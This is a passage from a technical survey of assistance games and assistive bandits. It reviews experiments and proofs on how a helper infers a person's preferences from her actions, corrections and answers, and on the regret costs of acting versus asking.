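Their experiments suggest that people usually do. Twelve computer science graduate students played a game in which they crossed a grid of 49 cells to fetch something such as wood or gold, opening a door to leave each cell. After each of the student's actions, the helper could open a door. With two versions of the helper, students took 55% and 51% fewer actions than the minimum they would have needed alone. Opening doors at random would have saved 25%, and a helper that knew the goal would have saved 78%. It couldn't have saved every action because the student always opened the first door.

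These helpers did not choose actions in order to learn. In simulations, Fern and colleagues let the helper plan up to three steps ahead and account for what it would learn. The saving rose from 54% to 62%, while the time per decision rose from 0.03 to 2.6 seconds. The simulated players behaved exactly as the helper's model predicted, so planning ahead would probably add less than these eight points with real people.

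In a second game, the students cooked one of eight dishes, and the helper could fetch, mix and heat ingredients. Because a student could not ignore what the helper had done, this game falls outside the helper action model. Two versions of the helper differed in how they estimated the value of each action. One acted readily and saved the students 64% of their actions. The other tended to wait until one recipe was much more likely than the rest, and it saved them 54%. In simulations of this game, looking ahead made no significant difference.

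The third test used records of 810 occasions on which someone opened or saved a file on a computer with 226 folders. A program suggested three folders, and a simulated user accepted a suggestion if it shortened the route. Reaching the right folder took an average of 2.6 clicks with the standard Windows suggestion and 1.37 with an existing research program that made its suggestions only once. Fern and colleagues' program considered every folder and revised its suggestions whenever the user ignored them. It averaged 1.23 clicks, and would have averaged 1.32 without the revisions. A user who ignores three suggestions and opens a different folder gives the program information about where the file is, without any extra effort.

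### A person who teaches

In these experiments, the helper assumed the person was only doing her task. If she also tries to make her goal clear, as the person in the paperclip example did, the helper has even less reason to wait.

That example belongs to a type of game that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues divided into two phases. The person can demonstrate in the learning phase, and the robot works alone in the deployment phase. Because the robot can learn nothing more during deployment, it does best to act as if the person's preferences were the average of those it still considers possible. A demonstration therefore matters only for its direct reward and for how it moves that average. As the example showed, the best demonstration can differ from how an expert would do the task alone.

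Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared the two kinds of demonstration in a simulated navigation task, where some areas of a map were worth more to the person than others. An expert's path went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little beyond where that spot was. An instructive path also visited a second good area, and the robot inferred a much more accurate map of what the person valued. Across 500 randomly drawn sets of preferences, the robot did significantly better after instructive demonstrations. However, a program generated these paths using the robot's method of interpreting them, which a real teacher would have to guess.

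In a cooking game studied by Malik and colleagues, a robot can help a person while it learns which dish she wants. She wants either a sandwich (two portions of bread and one of meat) or a soup (one of bread, one of meat and two of tomatoes), and at each step she and the robot can each prepare one portion. The robot might begin with the meat, which both dishes need. If she prepares bread or tomatoes meanwhile, the robot then adds another portion of the same ingredient. In the larger games that Malik and colleagues solved, the person sometimes made a move that was worse for the dish but a clearer sign of what she wanted. The robot learned faster as a result, and she was better off overall.

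### Reading an action as a message

A person behaves pedagogically when she chooses her actions partly for what they will tell the helper, and a helper is pragmatic when it interprets her actions with that in mind. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) works out how the two fit together. In one of its examples, a person wants soup, but the robot believes she wants salad. Only the salad needs spinach. On her second turn she does nothing. A robot that takes her actions literally, as if she were working alone, learns too little from this and never makes the soup. Given the same actions, a pragmatic robot reasons that someone who wanted salad would have used the turn to add spinach, so she must want soup.

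Fisac and colleagues also simulated a version with four recipes. The table shows how often the pair cooked the right one. As before, β measures how reliably the person picks better actions.

| Person's reliability | Person acts as if alone, robot reads her literally | Person teaches, robot reads her pragmatically |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

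Teaching barely helps when the person is very erratic, because the helper can't easily tell her signals from her mistakes. The person and the helper also need to agree on what a signal means. Fisac and colleagues give the example of a person who can press a blue or a red button to ask for a blue or a red object. Pressing the blue button to ask for the red object works just as well if both expect it, but fails if only one does.

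Pragmatic reading usually takes a lot of computation, because each side must reason about the other's reasoning. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac found conditions under which one round of this reasoning is enough, and the block-building game from earlier satisfies them. The person and the robot each have one block left to place. Shape A needs both blocks at the side, and shape B needs one at the side and one on top. Each correct block earns 1 and each wrong one loses 1. The robot gives A a probability of only 0.25.

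The robot first imagines a naive version of itself, which takes the person's actions literally and chooses its own with some noise (β = 1). If she put her block at the side, this naive robot would still favour B and would put its own block on top 60% of the time. If she put hers on top, it would be certain of B and would put its own at the side 88% of the time. A person who wants B can expect 1.20 if she starts at the side and 1.76 if she starts on top, so she will start on top. Only someone who wants A would start at the side, so the real robot can treat a block at the side as proof that she wants A, however unlikely that seemed before.

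Lazarski and Fernández Fisac proved that this single round yields the best possible pair of policies if every goal has its own distinguishing action and the person loses nothing by taking it. The pair then does as well as if the robot had known the goal from the start. The paperclip example doesn't qualify, because the person gives up a little to teach the robot.

The proof also assumes a person who always takes the better option, even if it is only slightly better. If the imagined robot is ten times as consistent (β = 10), the person who wants B expects 1.96 from the side and 2.00 from the top, a difference few real people would notice. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac checked their method by calculation in the block game and did not try it with people.

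They also responded to other researchers' objection that a pragmatic robot depends too much on the person really trying to teach. They argued that such a robot at least responds more to what she does, which gives her more control over the result. In the block game, a person who wants B but is not teaching starts at the side half the time, and the pragmatic robot then builds A. If B is wanted 75% of the time, the pragmatic robot builds the wrong shape in 37.5% of games with people who are not teaching. The literal robot always builds B, so it is wrong in 25% of games whether or not the person is teaching. The pragmatic robot is never wrong when the person is teaching, so it does better overall in this game as long as more than a third of people teach.

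### Learning from corrections in Minecraft

These games have only a handful of possible goals, but in Laidlaw and colleagues' Minecraft game, the player could want any of about 10⁴⁰⁰ structures. If all of them were equally likely, the entropy limit would allow more than 1,300 refusals, more than the number of cells in the building area. A helper can succeed only because real houses are much more predictable. Each correct block adds 1 to the reward and each wrong one subtracts 1, so a helper that considered only the next reward would place a block whenever it was more likely to be right than wrong.

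The program, AssistanceZero, predicts the player's next action and which type of block belongs in each cell, and it searches through possible sequences of actions to choose a move. Laidlaw and colleagues trained it with simulated players based on 18 recorded sessions with five people. Programs trained with near-perfectly rational simulated players were the worst helpers, because real players don't build that way.

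One experiment compared AssistanceZero with a program that imitated human builders and acted only when it was confident of the player's next action, much as a code-completion tool does. With the most suitable simulated player, the cautious program built about 2% of the house and reduced the player's building actions from 245 to 240. AssistanceZero built 26% and reduced them to 179.

Sixteen people then built a house alone, with AssistanceZero, with an imitation-based program further trained on an expert's help, and with a human expert. They rated the helpfulness of AssistanceZero at 3.1 out of 5, the imitation-based program at 1.7 and the expert at 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone.

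Several players were impressed by how the program responded to corrections like the one to the walls it had built too tall. Laidlaw and colleagues had not programmed any rule for this. A player who breaks the top block of a wall shows that the cell should be empty, and since most walls are level, the neighbouring cells should probably be empty too. The players' comments and individual episodes show how one small correction can give the program information it could otherwise have asked for, without it having to wait before it builds. They don't show how often the program drew the right conclusion.

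### Feedback while making a pizza

A robot can combine such reactions with what it sees of the person's own work. In *Learning Human Preferences over a Human-Robot Collaboration*, Candon, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied a robot arm that passed ingredients to a person making a pizza. Both knew which toppings the pizza needed, but the robot did not know what order the person wanted to add them in or how many containers she would tolerate on the table at once. It passed useful ingredients from the start and did not choose any action in order to learn.

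The person can give feedback by pressing a button to approve or reject what the robot has just done, and her own actions also count as feedback. If she adds the cheese when she could have added the sauce, the method treats adding cheese as the choice she preferred. This works because the same preferences are assumed to guide both her part of the job and the robot's.

In simulations of ten pizzas each, the error in the estimated preferences was 0.15 with both kinds of feedback, 0.24 with actions alone and 0.25 with buttons alone. When 21 people made three pizzas each, the errors were 0.85 with both kinds, 0.91 with actions alone and 1.01 with buttons alone, but the overall difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). Candon and colleagues also calculated how often a robot using each estimate would choose an action that conflicted with the person's preferences. It would do so 36%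 of the time with both kinds of feedback, 33% with actions alone and 47% with buttons alone. They ran the learning on recorded data afterwards, so the participants never worked with a robot that had adapted to them. Still, the robot seems to have learned at least as much from watching people cook as from the buttons they pressed to give it feedback.

### When wrong help does damage

The case for helping at once weakens when wrong help does serious harm. Counting refusals is a good measure of loss only if the person can refuse wrong help without harm. Shredding three contracts by mistake is far worse than opening three wrong drawers, though the count is the same. Fern and colleagues did not let their kitchen helper pour ingredients into the bowl, because nobody could undo it. When a mistake does lasting harm, waiting can be better, as in the desk example.

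The helper also needs the person's behaviour to reveal what she wants. The halving proof assumes that she takes every acceptable offer and refuses all others. If she uses the wrong drawer out of politeness, the helper gets no refusal to learn from, and if she closes the right one by mistake, the helper rules out her true goal for good. Some of the students in the door game kept to a fixed route whatever the helper did. Other people are still finding out what they like, so even a deliberate choice may be weak evidence of what they will want next week. People who can't do the task alone are harder still to help in this way, though they may need the help most. Someone who doesn't know how to cook, for example, reveals very little by standing in front of the shelves.

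Finally, the person has to be able to decline the help. In the kitchen game, a student who got the wrong ingredient from the helper had to put it back. The 64% saving shows that a helper can do well without the guarantee, at least when its mistakes are easy to reverse. But the person's freedom to do something else also let the helper learn what she wanted. If it fetches the flour before she has reached for anything, it never sees which ingredient she would have chosen.

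## When does helping hide the preferences the helper needs to see?

The person in the kitchen game knew which dish she was making, so a helper that missed one clue would soon get another. A person who hasn't found out what she likes is harder to help. Someone with a new desk may not know whether she prefers to face the window or the wall until she has worked both ways for a while. A helper that always arranges the desk itself never sees what she would have chosen, but one that only watches sees choices she makes before she knows what she likes.

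Researchers who study assistance games usually leave this problem out by assuming that the person knows her objective from the start, as Lazarski and Fernández Fisac still did in 2026. Chan and colleagues dropped that assumption in their assistive bandit.

### A person who is still finding out

The game has N arms, such as N ways to lay out a desk. Each arm has an average reward, which measures how much the person enjoys it, and neither player knows these averages at the start. In each round:

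1. The person suggests an arm, based on what she has tried so far and how much she liked it.
2. The helper uses that arm or a different one.
3. The person experiences the result. The helper knows which arm she suggested and which one it used, but never how much she enjoyed it.

The helper now needs a belief about what the person has learned so far as well as about her preferences, because a suggestion from someone who has tried every layout is better evidence of what she prefers than the same suggestion from a newcomer. The helper can always do as well as she would alone by copying all her suggestions. It can't do better than the best possible lone learner, since it knows no more about the rewards than that learner would. But few people learn that well, so there is usually room to help.

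### Who acts first

In the version just described, the helper can override the person. It hears her suggestion in every round whatever it does next, so it never has to stop helping to watch her.

Chan and colleagues also studied two other versions. In one, the person and the helper take turns choosing. The helper sees what she chooses on her turns and can't arrange to see more. This is harder for both of them. The helper has to act in early rounds, when it knows little, and she has to act in late rounds, when the best arm may already be clear but she might still choose the wrong one.

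In the other version, the helper goes first and either picks an arm itself or leaves the round to her. If it picks, it never finds out what she would have chosen, as when a helper lays out the desk before the owner arrives. This is the only version in which the helper has to choose between acting and watching. But in all three, the helper affects which arms she gets to try, and so what it can learn from her later choices.

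### Copying a learner

If the person already knows what she likes, the helper has an easy job. Suppose she picks her favourite arm more often than any other but sometimes slips, and the helper always uses the arm she has suggested most often. Chan and colleagues proved that the total regret then stays below a fixed limit, however long the game lasts:

regret ≤ Σ (μ* − μᵢ) / (√f* − √fᵢ)²

Here μ* and μᵢ are the average rewards of the best arm and of another arm i, f* and fᵢ are how often she suggests them, and the sum runs over all the arms except the best. Suppose she rates one layout at 8 and another at 6, and suggests the better one 70% of the time. The pair will lose at most 24 points in total on average, even over a thousand evenings. If she suggests it 90% of the time, they will lose at most 5. Someone who starts without knowing the rewards can't match this, because their regret must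 grow at least logarithmically with the number of rounds.

The same helper can fail permanently if the person is still learning. Suppose the owner knows that her old layout is worth 5 every evening. A new layout is worth 10 on 70% of evenings and 0 on the rest, so it averages 7. She tries the new one first, and after that she always suggests whichever has the better average so far. If the first evening goes badly, which happens 30% of the time, her average for the new layout is 0 and she goes back to suggesting the old one. A helper that uses her most frequent suggestion, and her latest one in a tie, also goes back to the old layout. Neither will ever try the new layout again, so they lose an average of 2 points an evening.

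After a hundred evenings, she will have suggested the old layout 99 times. A helper that treats each suggestion as separate evidence will be almost certain that she prefers it, but all 99 result from one bad evening. Chan and colleagues proved that this kind of failure can happen whenever a helper copies the most frequent choice of a greedy learner, someone who always picks what has worked best so far.

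The owner would have made the same mistake alone. A better helper could have prevented it by using the new layout on an ever smaller share of evenings, such as evenings 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. She would then have kept gaining experience of it until her average for it settled near 7 and she began to suggest it. Chan and colleagues proved that a helper of this kind is consistent, which means that the average regret per round falls to zero. The helper must keep trying every arm at a declining rate and otherwise use the person's most frequent suggestion. The person only has to suggest the arm with the best average so far more often than any other.

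Consistency is a weak guarantee because it doesn't limit how long the helper takes to learn. If the owner changed her mind after a hundred evenings, a helper that counted all her suggestions equally would take about another hundred evenings to follow her new preference.

### How much a choice can reveal

Some people who choose badly on their own are very easy to help. A person following a simple rule called win-stay, lose-shift repeats an option if it was good last time and switches at random if it was bad. Suppose layout A pleases the owner on 80% of evenings and layout B on 60%. She switches after 20% of her evenings with A and 40% of her evenings with B, so she spends a third of her time with B. That loses her one good evening in every fifteen compared with always using A, and she never improves.

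But an overriding helper can learn everything it needs from her suggestions. If it used A yesterday, her suggesting A today means she enjoyed it, while suggesting B means she didn't. The helper can therefore run the best known bandit method as if it saw her rewards directly. Chan and colleagues proved that when every reward is either good or bad, the pair can match the lowest regret that any lone learner could achieve. She could even stop choosing sensibly and suggest one arm to mean "good" and another to mean "bad". This works less well if her choices take effect, because she then gets whatever arm she uses as a signal.

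Chan and colleagues also worked out how much the person's choices must reveal if the helper is to do well. The measure is mutual information, the number of bits that her choices give about which arm is best. Suppose all N arms are equally likely to be the best one, and the helper picks a wrong arm in round t with probability at most f. Fano's inequality, a standard result about guessing from incomplete evidence, says that the remaining uncertainty about the best arm is then at most 1 + f · log₂N bits. There were log₂N bits of uncertainty to begin with, so her choices must have supplied at least

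(1 − f) · log₂N − 1

bits. With sixteen layouts and an error rate of 10%, this comes to 0.9 × 4 − 1 = 2.6 bits. With only two layouts the formula never rises above zero, so it sets no useful requirement.

A person's choices can't reveal more about the best arm than her own experience has taught her. A helper that each round picks the arm most likely to be her favourite may therefore do badly, even if its reasoning is perfect, because she never tries enough of the alternatives to have an informed opinion.

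How much she prefers one option to another is harder to learn than which one she prefers. In *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) studied an observer that only watches a learner's choices. They proved that its error about the value of an inferior option can't, in general, shrink faster than 1/√n, where n is the average number of times the learner tries that option. Halving the error therefore takes about four times as many tries, but a good learner soon gives up on bad options. Someone who tries layouts at random for a fixed period and then keeps her favourite reveals even less, because her choices show which layout she likes best but not by how much. That is enough to pick a layout for her, but not to decide whether a better one justifies an hour of moving furniture.

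Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026), in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, instead try to infer what the learner currently believes about her options. While she is still trying several of them, how often she picks each one shows how far apart she thinks they are in value. Their method recovers these differences from estimates of her choice probabilities. It worked in simulations, but it becomes unreliable once she settles on one option. Suppose one owner uses her second-favourite layout one evening in a thousand, and another uses hers one evening in ten thousand. They may feel quite differently about those layouts, but their choices over a hundred evenings will probably look identical. A helper that needs to know how strong a preference is should therefore watch while the person is still experimenting.

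### Fifty rounds with simulated people

To test these ideas, Chan and colleagues simulated a game with four arms and 50 rounds. Each arm gave a reward of 1 with some fixed probability and 0 otherwise, and the four probabilities were drawn at random for each game. The simulated person followed one of five learning rules. One was win-stay, lose-shift, and another chose at random 10% of the time and otherwise chose the arm that looked best. Thompson sampling chooses each arm with a probability equal to the learner's belief that it is the best. The upper-credible-limit rule favours arms that might be very good, and researchers have used it to model human behaviour. The Gittins index is the optimal rule for an endless bandit problem in which later rewards are discounted.

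For each rule, Chan and colleagues trained a neural network as the helper and averaged the regret over 100,000 games. They also trained a helper for a person who already knew the best arm and made only occasional mistakes, then paired that helper with the learners. The table shows how much each helper changed the total reward when it could override the person.

| How the person learns | Helper trained for that rule | Helper that assumes she already knows |
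|---|---|---|
| Mostly greedy | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Upper credible limit | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Gittins index | −0.71 | −1.50 |

With the right helper, the person who used win-stay, lose-shift had a regret of 3.5. The best unassisted learner, who used the Gittins index, had a regret of 3.2. The helper trained for that learner did slightly worse than if it had copied her, because the training found only an approximate solution.

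When the helper assumed that the person already knew what she liked, its help was worse than none for every learner but one. Part of the reason is overconfidence. In a separate test, Chan and colleagues inferred the arms' values from only five of the person's choices. For three of the five learners, an observer that assumed she already knew what she liked made a worse estimate than if it had seen no choices.

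A helper can sometimes be useful even when its model of how the person learns isn't exactly right. The helper trained for a mostly greedy person also improved the results of the other three imperfect learners. But the helper trained for the Gittins index lowered the reward of every learner except the upper-credible-limit one.

The simulations also supported the result about information. Chan and colleagues measured how much each learner's first five choices revealed about the best arm, and they tested more and less random versions of two of the rules. The more the choices revealed, the lower the regret with help (a correlation of −0.82). Less random learners were generally easier to help, because a helper can learn more from a choice that follows a predictable rule.

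### Explore, observe, exploit

When the helper had to go first, it learned in training to start by trying the arms about equally often itself. It then let the person choose for several rounds and watched what she picked. In the remaining rounds, it used the arm she seemed to like best. When the person already knew her preferences, the helper skipped the first stage.

"Explore" here means giving the person experience. The helper does all the choosing and learns nothing about her preferences from it, so exploring is almost the opposite of withdrawing. The helper has no reason yet to think one arm is better than another, so it expects to lose no immediate reward by trying them all. It holds back only in the second stage, when it stops acting to see what she does.

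To see why the order matters, suppose an owner will use her desk for a hundred evenings and there are two layouts for it. Her enjoyment of each is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, and she needs one evening with a layout to learn how much she likes it.

A helper that watches first sees her pick a layout at random. If it takes this as her preference and repeats it, she can expect a total of 500. If the helper instead sets up one layout on the first evening and the other on the second, she knows which she prefers by the third. The helper lets her choose that evening and repeats her choice from then on. The better of the two layouts is worth 6.67 on average, so she can expect 2 × 5 + 98 × 6.67, or about 663.

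A greedy owner left alone would expect about 644. She does worse than with the second helper because she never tries the other layout if the first is worth more than 5. The second helper improves only slightly on leaving her alone, but a helper that watches too early and then takes over leaves her far worse off than one that stays away.

*Learning the Optimal Recommendation from Explorative Users* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2021) arrives at a similar order for recommender systems. Its simulated user accepts a recommendation unless she is confident that something else is better, and the system sees only whether she accepts. Early acceptances reveal little, because a curious user will try almost anything. The system therefore starts by recommending each item until she rejects it, then moves on to the next, so that she gains experience with few unwelcome suggestions. It keeps every item as a candidate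 during this stage. Later, it starts to drop items for good when she rejects them, until one is left.

Learning this way takes much longer than it would if the system could see how much she enjoyed each item. If δ is the acceptable chance of settling on the wrong item, the number of recommendations the system needs grows in proportion to 1/δ instead of log(1/δ). Reducing δ from 10% to 0.1% multiplies 1/δ by 100 but log(1/δ) by only 3. Yao and colleagues proved that no other method can avoid this growth.

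### Simulated learners and real ones

Lawrence Chan, the assistive bandit paper's first author, criticised it in 2026, saying that the setting might be too simple to be interesting and that even a toy application with real human data would have made the paper much stronger. Chan thought the main contribution was the proof that ignoring a person's learning can lead to permanent failure. The win-stay, lose-shift result, which the paper called surprising, now seemed fairly obvious to Chan. Chan also thought that training a neural network on simulated people had avoided the question of how to build the idea into a practical helper. According to Chan, hardly anyone in AI safety had built on the work, partly because assistance games were too hard to apply to large models.

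*Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (Koller, Patten and Vincze, 2021) is one of the few direct extensions. Its simulated person avoids risk more than is good for her, and the helper, which also sees what kind of result each choice produced, tries to correct for this. When the riskier arm was better, help raised her average return from 82.0 to 84.1, an increase that was not quite statistically significant. When the safer arm was better, her caution suited the situation, and the helper's correction lowered her return from 161.4 to 159.2.

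People seem to stop experimenting too early, as the greedy learner does. In *Preference Discovery*, Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2019) had 646 people repeatedly spend a budget on bread and ten imaginary fruits. Participants knew the bread's value but had only a rough guess of each fruit's value until they bought it, and they earned real money according to the true values. Half of those who played 20 rounds had tried everything by the end, compared with 16% of those who played ten. In the 20-round version, 86% bought nothing new in the last three rounds, so their choices looked settled whether or not they had found the best fruits.

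By then participants undervalued the fruits on average. Someone who overestimates a fruit buys it and learns its value, while someone who underestimates it may never try it. A theoretical follow-up, *A Theory of Preference Discovery* (Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig, 2025), likewise concludes that choices eventually stabilise, but not necessarily at the person's true preferences. The experiment can't show how people discover real tastes, because the experimenters assigned the values. But it suggests that a helper shouldn't take steady behaviour as proof that someone knows what she likes.

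A helper can't give people new experiences if they ignore its suggestions. Pandya, Huang and colleagues studied this in *Human-AI Learning Performance in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2018). They had 52 people play six slot machines for 30 pulls at a time, once alone and once with each of four programs. Before each pull with a program, the person chose a machine, saw the program's suggestion and could then switch. One program was mostly greedy, and another chose at random 90% of the time. The third used UCB, a standard method that favours machines that have been tried less, and the fourth used a version of UCB that explored less as the game went on.

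People changed their choice to match the suggestion only about 4% of the time, or roughly once per game. But the suggestions affected what they did later. When playing alone, they took an average of 5.4 pulls to choose a machine that the fourth program would have suggested, compared with fewer than two when they could see its suggestions.

The programs that played best alone were not always the best helpers. The two UCB programs had almost the same regret alone, 23 and 22, and people playing alone also averaged 23. Yet people did about 6 points better with the fourth program than with ordinary UCB, and better than either they or the program did alone. The mostly greedy program had a much higher regret alone, 36, but people did about as well with it as with ordinary UCB.

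People also seemed to benefit from programs that explored the way they did. Pandya and colleagues sorted the participants by hand into 21 who explored early and then settled down and 31 who kept exploring. In the first group, 57% got their best result with the fourth program, compared with 16% of the second group. The second group more often did best with the mostly greedy program.

This study tests only part of the assistive bandit. The programs based their suggestions on the payoffs, so they didn't have to infer anyone's preferences from choices, and they could never override a person or act first. The results suggest that a helper trained on simulated people may misjudge how much experience its suggestions will give a real person. For instance, it might count a layout as tried because it had recommended it, even though the owner had ignored the recommendation or would only act on it a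 week later.

Fitting the model of learning to real behaviour can make the simulated person more realistic. In *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023) recorded 12 people learning to steer a robot arm with hand gestures and trained a neural network to predict how their understanding of the arm changed. The robot then used this model to teach ten other people. It exaggerated the arm's sideways drift at first so that they would notice it, and they steered significantly better than when they practised without its help. But these people were learning how a machine moves, which the researchers already knew. A helper that tries to help someone discover what she likes has no known answer to check her progress against.

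## How much does learning cost when help and questions compete for the same turns?

In most of the cases so far, the helper learned from the person's response to its help, such as refusing an offer, undoing a mistake or suggesting a different arm. Some help gets no such response. A program that files someone's papers overnight may never find out whether she liked the result unless it asks, and every question takes time it could have spent filing. The helper then has to decide how many turns to use for questions.

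### Visible and hidden payoffs

A helper faces a bandit problem that lasts T rounds, and each round of help is worth between 0 and 1 to the person. If the helper sees these payoffs, it learns just by helping. After t rounds, its estimates are off by about 1/√t, because averaging four times as many noisy results halves the error. The helper will mostly confuse options whose values differ by less than that error, so it loses about 1/√t in round t. Over T rounds, these losses add up to about 2√T.

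Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020), in *Active Reinforcement Learning*, studied a bandit with hidden payoffs, in which the chooser sees a payoff only if it pays a fixed cost c. If a helper asks n questions and then relies on the answers, its total loss is roughly

loss ≈ cn + T / √n

Here cn is the cost of the questions, and T / √n is the loss from acting on estimates that are still off by about 1/√n. One more question adds c to the loss and saves about T / (2n^(3/2)). The total is lowest where these two amounts are equal, which gives

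n = (T / 2c)^(2/3)

and a loss of about 1.89 · c^(1/3) · T^(2/3).

When c = 1, each question loses as much value as a perfect turn of help would provide. Over 1,000 turns, the helper should then ask about 63 questions. It loses 63 from asking them and 126 from its remaining mistakes, for a total loss of 189. With visible payoffs, it would have lost about 63.

| Turns | Best number of questions | Loss with hidden payoffs | Loss with visible payoffs |
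|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63 | 189 | 63 |
| 8,000 | 252 | 756 | 179 |
| 1,000,000 | 6,300 | 18,900 | 2,000 |

These figures leave out constants that depend on the number of options and how noisy the answers are. If the error were 8/√n instead of 1/√n, the best number of questions would be four times as large, but the growth rates would stay the same. To halve its average loss per turn, the helper needs a job four times as long if payoffs are visible and eight times as long if they are hidden.

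The helper doesn't have to find the exact best number of questions. In the 1,000-turn example, asking half the best number raises the total loss by 11%, and asking twice the best number raises it by 14%. The total loss also grows more slowly than the loss from each question. If each question causes eight times as much loss, the helper should ask a quarter as many, and its total loss only doubles.

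Tucker, Biddulph and colleagues proved in *Bandits with Costly Reward Observations* that no method can improve on this growth in the worst case. For any method the helper uses, there are bandits in which its loss grows at least as fast as c^(1/3) · T^(2/3).

### How far apart the options are

The worst case is a moderate difference between two options. If their values differ by Δ, the helper needs about 1/Δ² questions to tell them apart, and asking them loses about c/Δ² in value. If it picks the wrong option without asking, it loses TΔ over the whole job. The two losses are equal when Δ = (c/T)^(1/3). In the 1,000-turn example, this happens at Δ = 0.1, where each loss is about 100.

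With a difference of only 0.01, the helper would need 10,000 questions to avoid a loss of 10, so it should guess. With a difference of 0.5, about four questions could prevent a loss of 500. Four answers might still mislead it, and the number it needs to be reliably right grows with the logarithm of T, from about 28 for a job of 1,000 turns to 55 for a job of a million. A helper that allowed for the worst case would ask 6,300 questions in the longer job.

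The helper doesn't know the difference between the options before it asks, so Tucker and colleagues have it keep asking until one option is clearly better, or until the largest difference still plausible is too small to be worth resolving. They also tested a more general rule that has the helper ask whenever the answer would lower an upper limit on its future loss by more than the cost of the question.

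Krueger and colleagues had proposed a different rule. They pointed out that a single answer rarely changes which option looks best, so a helper that values questions one at a time will stop asking too early, as in the desk example. Their helper estimates how many questions in a row the second-best option would need to catch up. It asks only if the loss from asking that many questions is small enough compared with the loss it expects from settling now.

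In simulations with two options, Tucker and colleagues found that this earlier rule settled on an option sooner and picked the wrong one more often. That did little harm when the options were close or the job was short. Their own general rule did better with larger differences and longer jobs. They also tested their rule on records from Yahoo's front page, where the program chose among 20 articles for each visitor. The rule did as well as a model that was fitted to all the records in advance and had no answers counted against it.

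Krueger and colleagues add that some questions are worthless, however easy they are to ask. Every game of chess starts from the same position, so a player gains nothing by finding out how much someone enjoys looking at it. Likewise, a helper doesn't need to know what the owner thinks of a lamp that will stay on her desk whatever the helper does.

### Ask first, then commit

Schur, Lago and Fiez (2026) proved in *The Price of Knowledge* that a helper loses nothing by asking all its questions at the start, rather than spreading them over the job, and then using a single option for the rest. If a helper mixes questions with unobserved help, moving its questions to the front doesn't change the probabilities of the answers, because it learned nothing in the other rounds. It can then pick at random one of the options it would have used in those rounds and repeat it, with the same expected loss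 as before.

The helper can still use each answer to decide whether to ask another question. But if it learns nothing from helping and the person's preferences stay the same, it has no reason to help for a while and then ask more questions.

Schur and colleagues also allow some questions to cost more than others. An inferior option that is worse by Δ and costs c to ask about adds (Δ + c)/Δ² to the difficulty of the problem. The numerator includes Δ because the person has to put up with the inferior option while the helper asks about it. When options resemble one another, the helper can avoid a high-cost question by asking lower-cost ones about similar options. For example, it might learn how formal someone likes her legal letters from a few questions about short emails.

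### Where the growth rates come from

Partial monitoring is the general theory of repeated choices in which the chooser may not see its own payoffs. *Cleaning up the neighborhood* (2018) completed a classification of all such problems with finitely many actions and outcomes. The worst-case loss can grow in only four ways, apart from logarithmic factors:

| Loss over T rounds | What the helper can learn | Example |
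|---|---|---|
| Zero | It has nothing to learn | One layout is best whatever the owner wants |
| √T | It can compare good options while using them | The owner rates each layout she gets |
| T^(2/3) | It can compare them only by doing something clearly worse | The owner answers questions, but each one uses up a turn |
| T | It can't tell which option is better | Both layouts get the same response, and the owner takes no questions |

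*On the Minimax Regret in Online Ranking with Top-k Feedback* (2023) classes these problems as trivial, easy, hard or hopeless, and separates easy from hard by whether getting information means a small loss or a large one. More exactly, the difference is whether that loss shrinks as the helper gets closer to the right answer. *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision-Making* (2023) describes the easy problems as those in which the loss is at most proportional to the helper's remaining error. In the hard ones, the helper may have to lose a constant amount per round.

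If two layouts differ in value by 0.01, the helper needs about 10,000 observations to tell them apart, whether it learns by using them or by asking questions. Using the worse layout for all 10,000 days would lose only 100 in total. Asking 10,000 questions would lose 10,000 if each question reduces value by 1.

A helper can therefore gain a lot from even a noisy reaction to its work, because a reaction that reveals the payoff turns a hard problem into an easy one. The refusals in Fern and colleagues' model are even more informative, so their number has a fixed limit instead of growing with T.

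### Rules for choosing what to ask

A comparison can also be part of the help. In a dueling bandit, the helper offers two options each round, such as two drafts of a reply, and learns only which one the person prefers. The loss is usually measured as how far the two options fall short of her favourite, on average. If three styles of draft are worth 10, 8 and 5 to her, comparing the best two loses 1 and comparing the worst two loses 3.5. Once the helper knows her favourite, it can offer that style twice and lose nothing. Under standard assumptions about her preferences, the total loss over T rounds grows only as √T. But if she had to judge two sample drafts before the helper started on the real reply, every comparison would use up time however good the samples were, and the problem would be hard again.

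The helper can choose its drafts by Thompson sampling. For each draft, it draws one set of preferences from its belief about what she wants and acts as if they were hers. Drawing twice gives it a pair of drafts to compare. The two draws often differ while the helper is unsure and nearly always agree once it is confident.

However, a helper can't use Thompson sampling to decide when to ask a question. Thompson sampling draws one set of preferences the person might have and acts as if it were certainly correct. A question would then use up a turn with no benefit, so the helper would never ask. Krueger and colleagues note that optimistic rules such as UCB fail for the same reason. Under every set of preferences the person might have, some other action is better than asking.

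Information-directed sampling deals with this by comparing what an action loses now with what it teaches. The helper chooses how likely it is to take each action so as to minimise

(expected loss this turn)² / (expected information about the best action)

In the earlier desk example, the right layout is worth 10 a day and the wrong one −10. Assume that laying out the desk teaches the helper nothing, while asking takes a whole day and reveals the owner's preference. Compared with choosing the right layout, asking loses 10, while guessing loses an average of 6 if the helper is 70% sure and 2 if it is 90% sure. Under this rule, the helper always asks when it is 70% sure, asks 25% of the time when it is 90% sure, and asks only 2% of the time when it is 99% sure.

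*Information Directed Sampling for Linear Partial Monitoring* (2020) shows that regret under this approach grows as √T in easy problems and T^(2/3) in hard ones. *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Nonstochastic Linear Partial Monitoring* (2025) gives the same rates as lower limits, up to logarithmic factors, for problems whose payoffs can change over time. But the basic formula doesn't account for how many turns are left. A helper that is 70% sure would still ask on the last day, when it could no longer use the answer.

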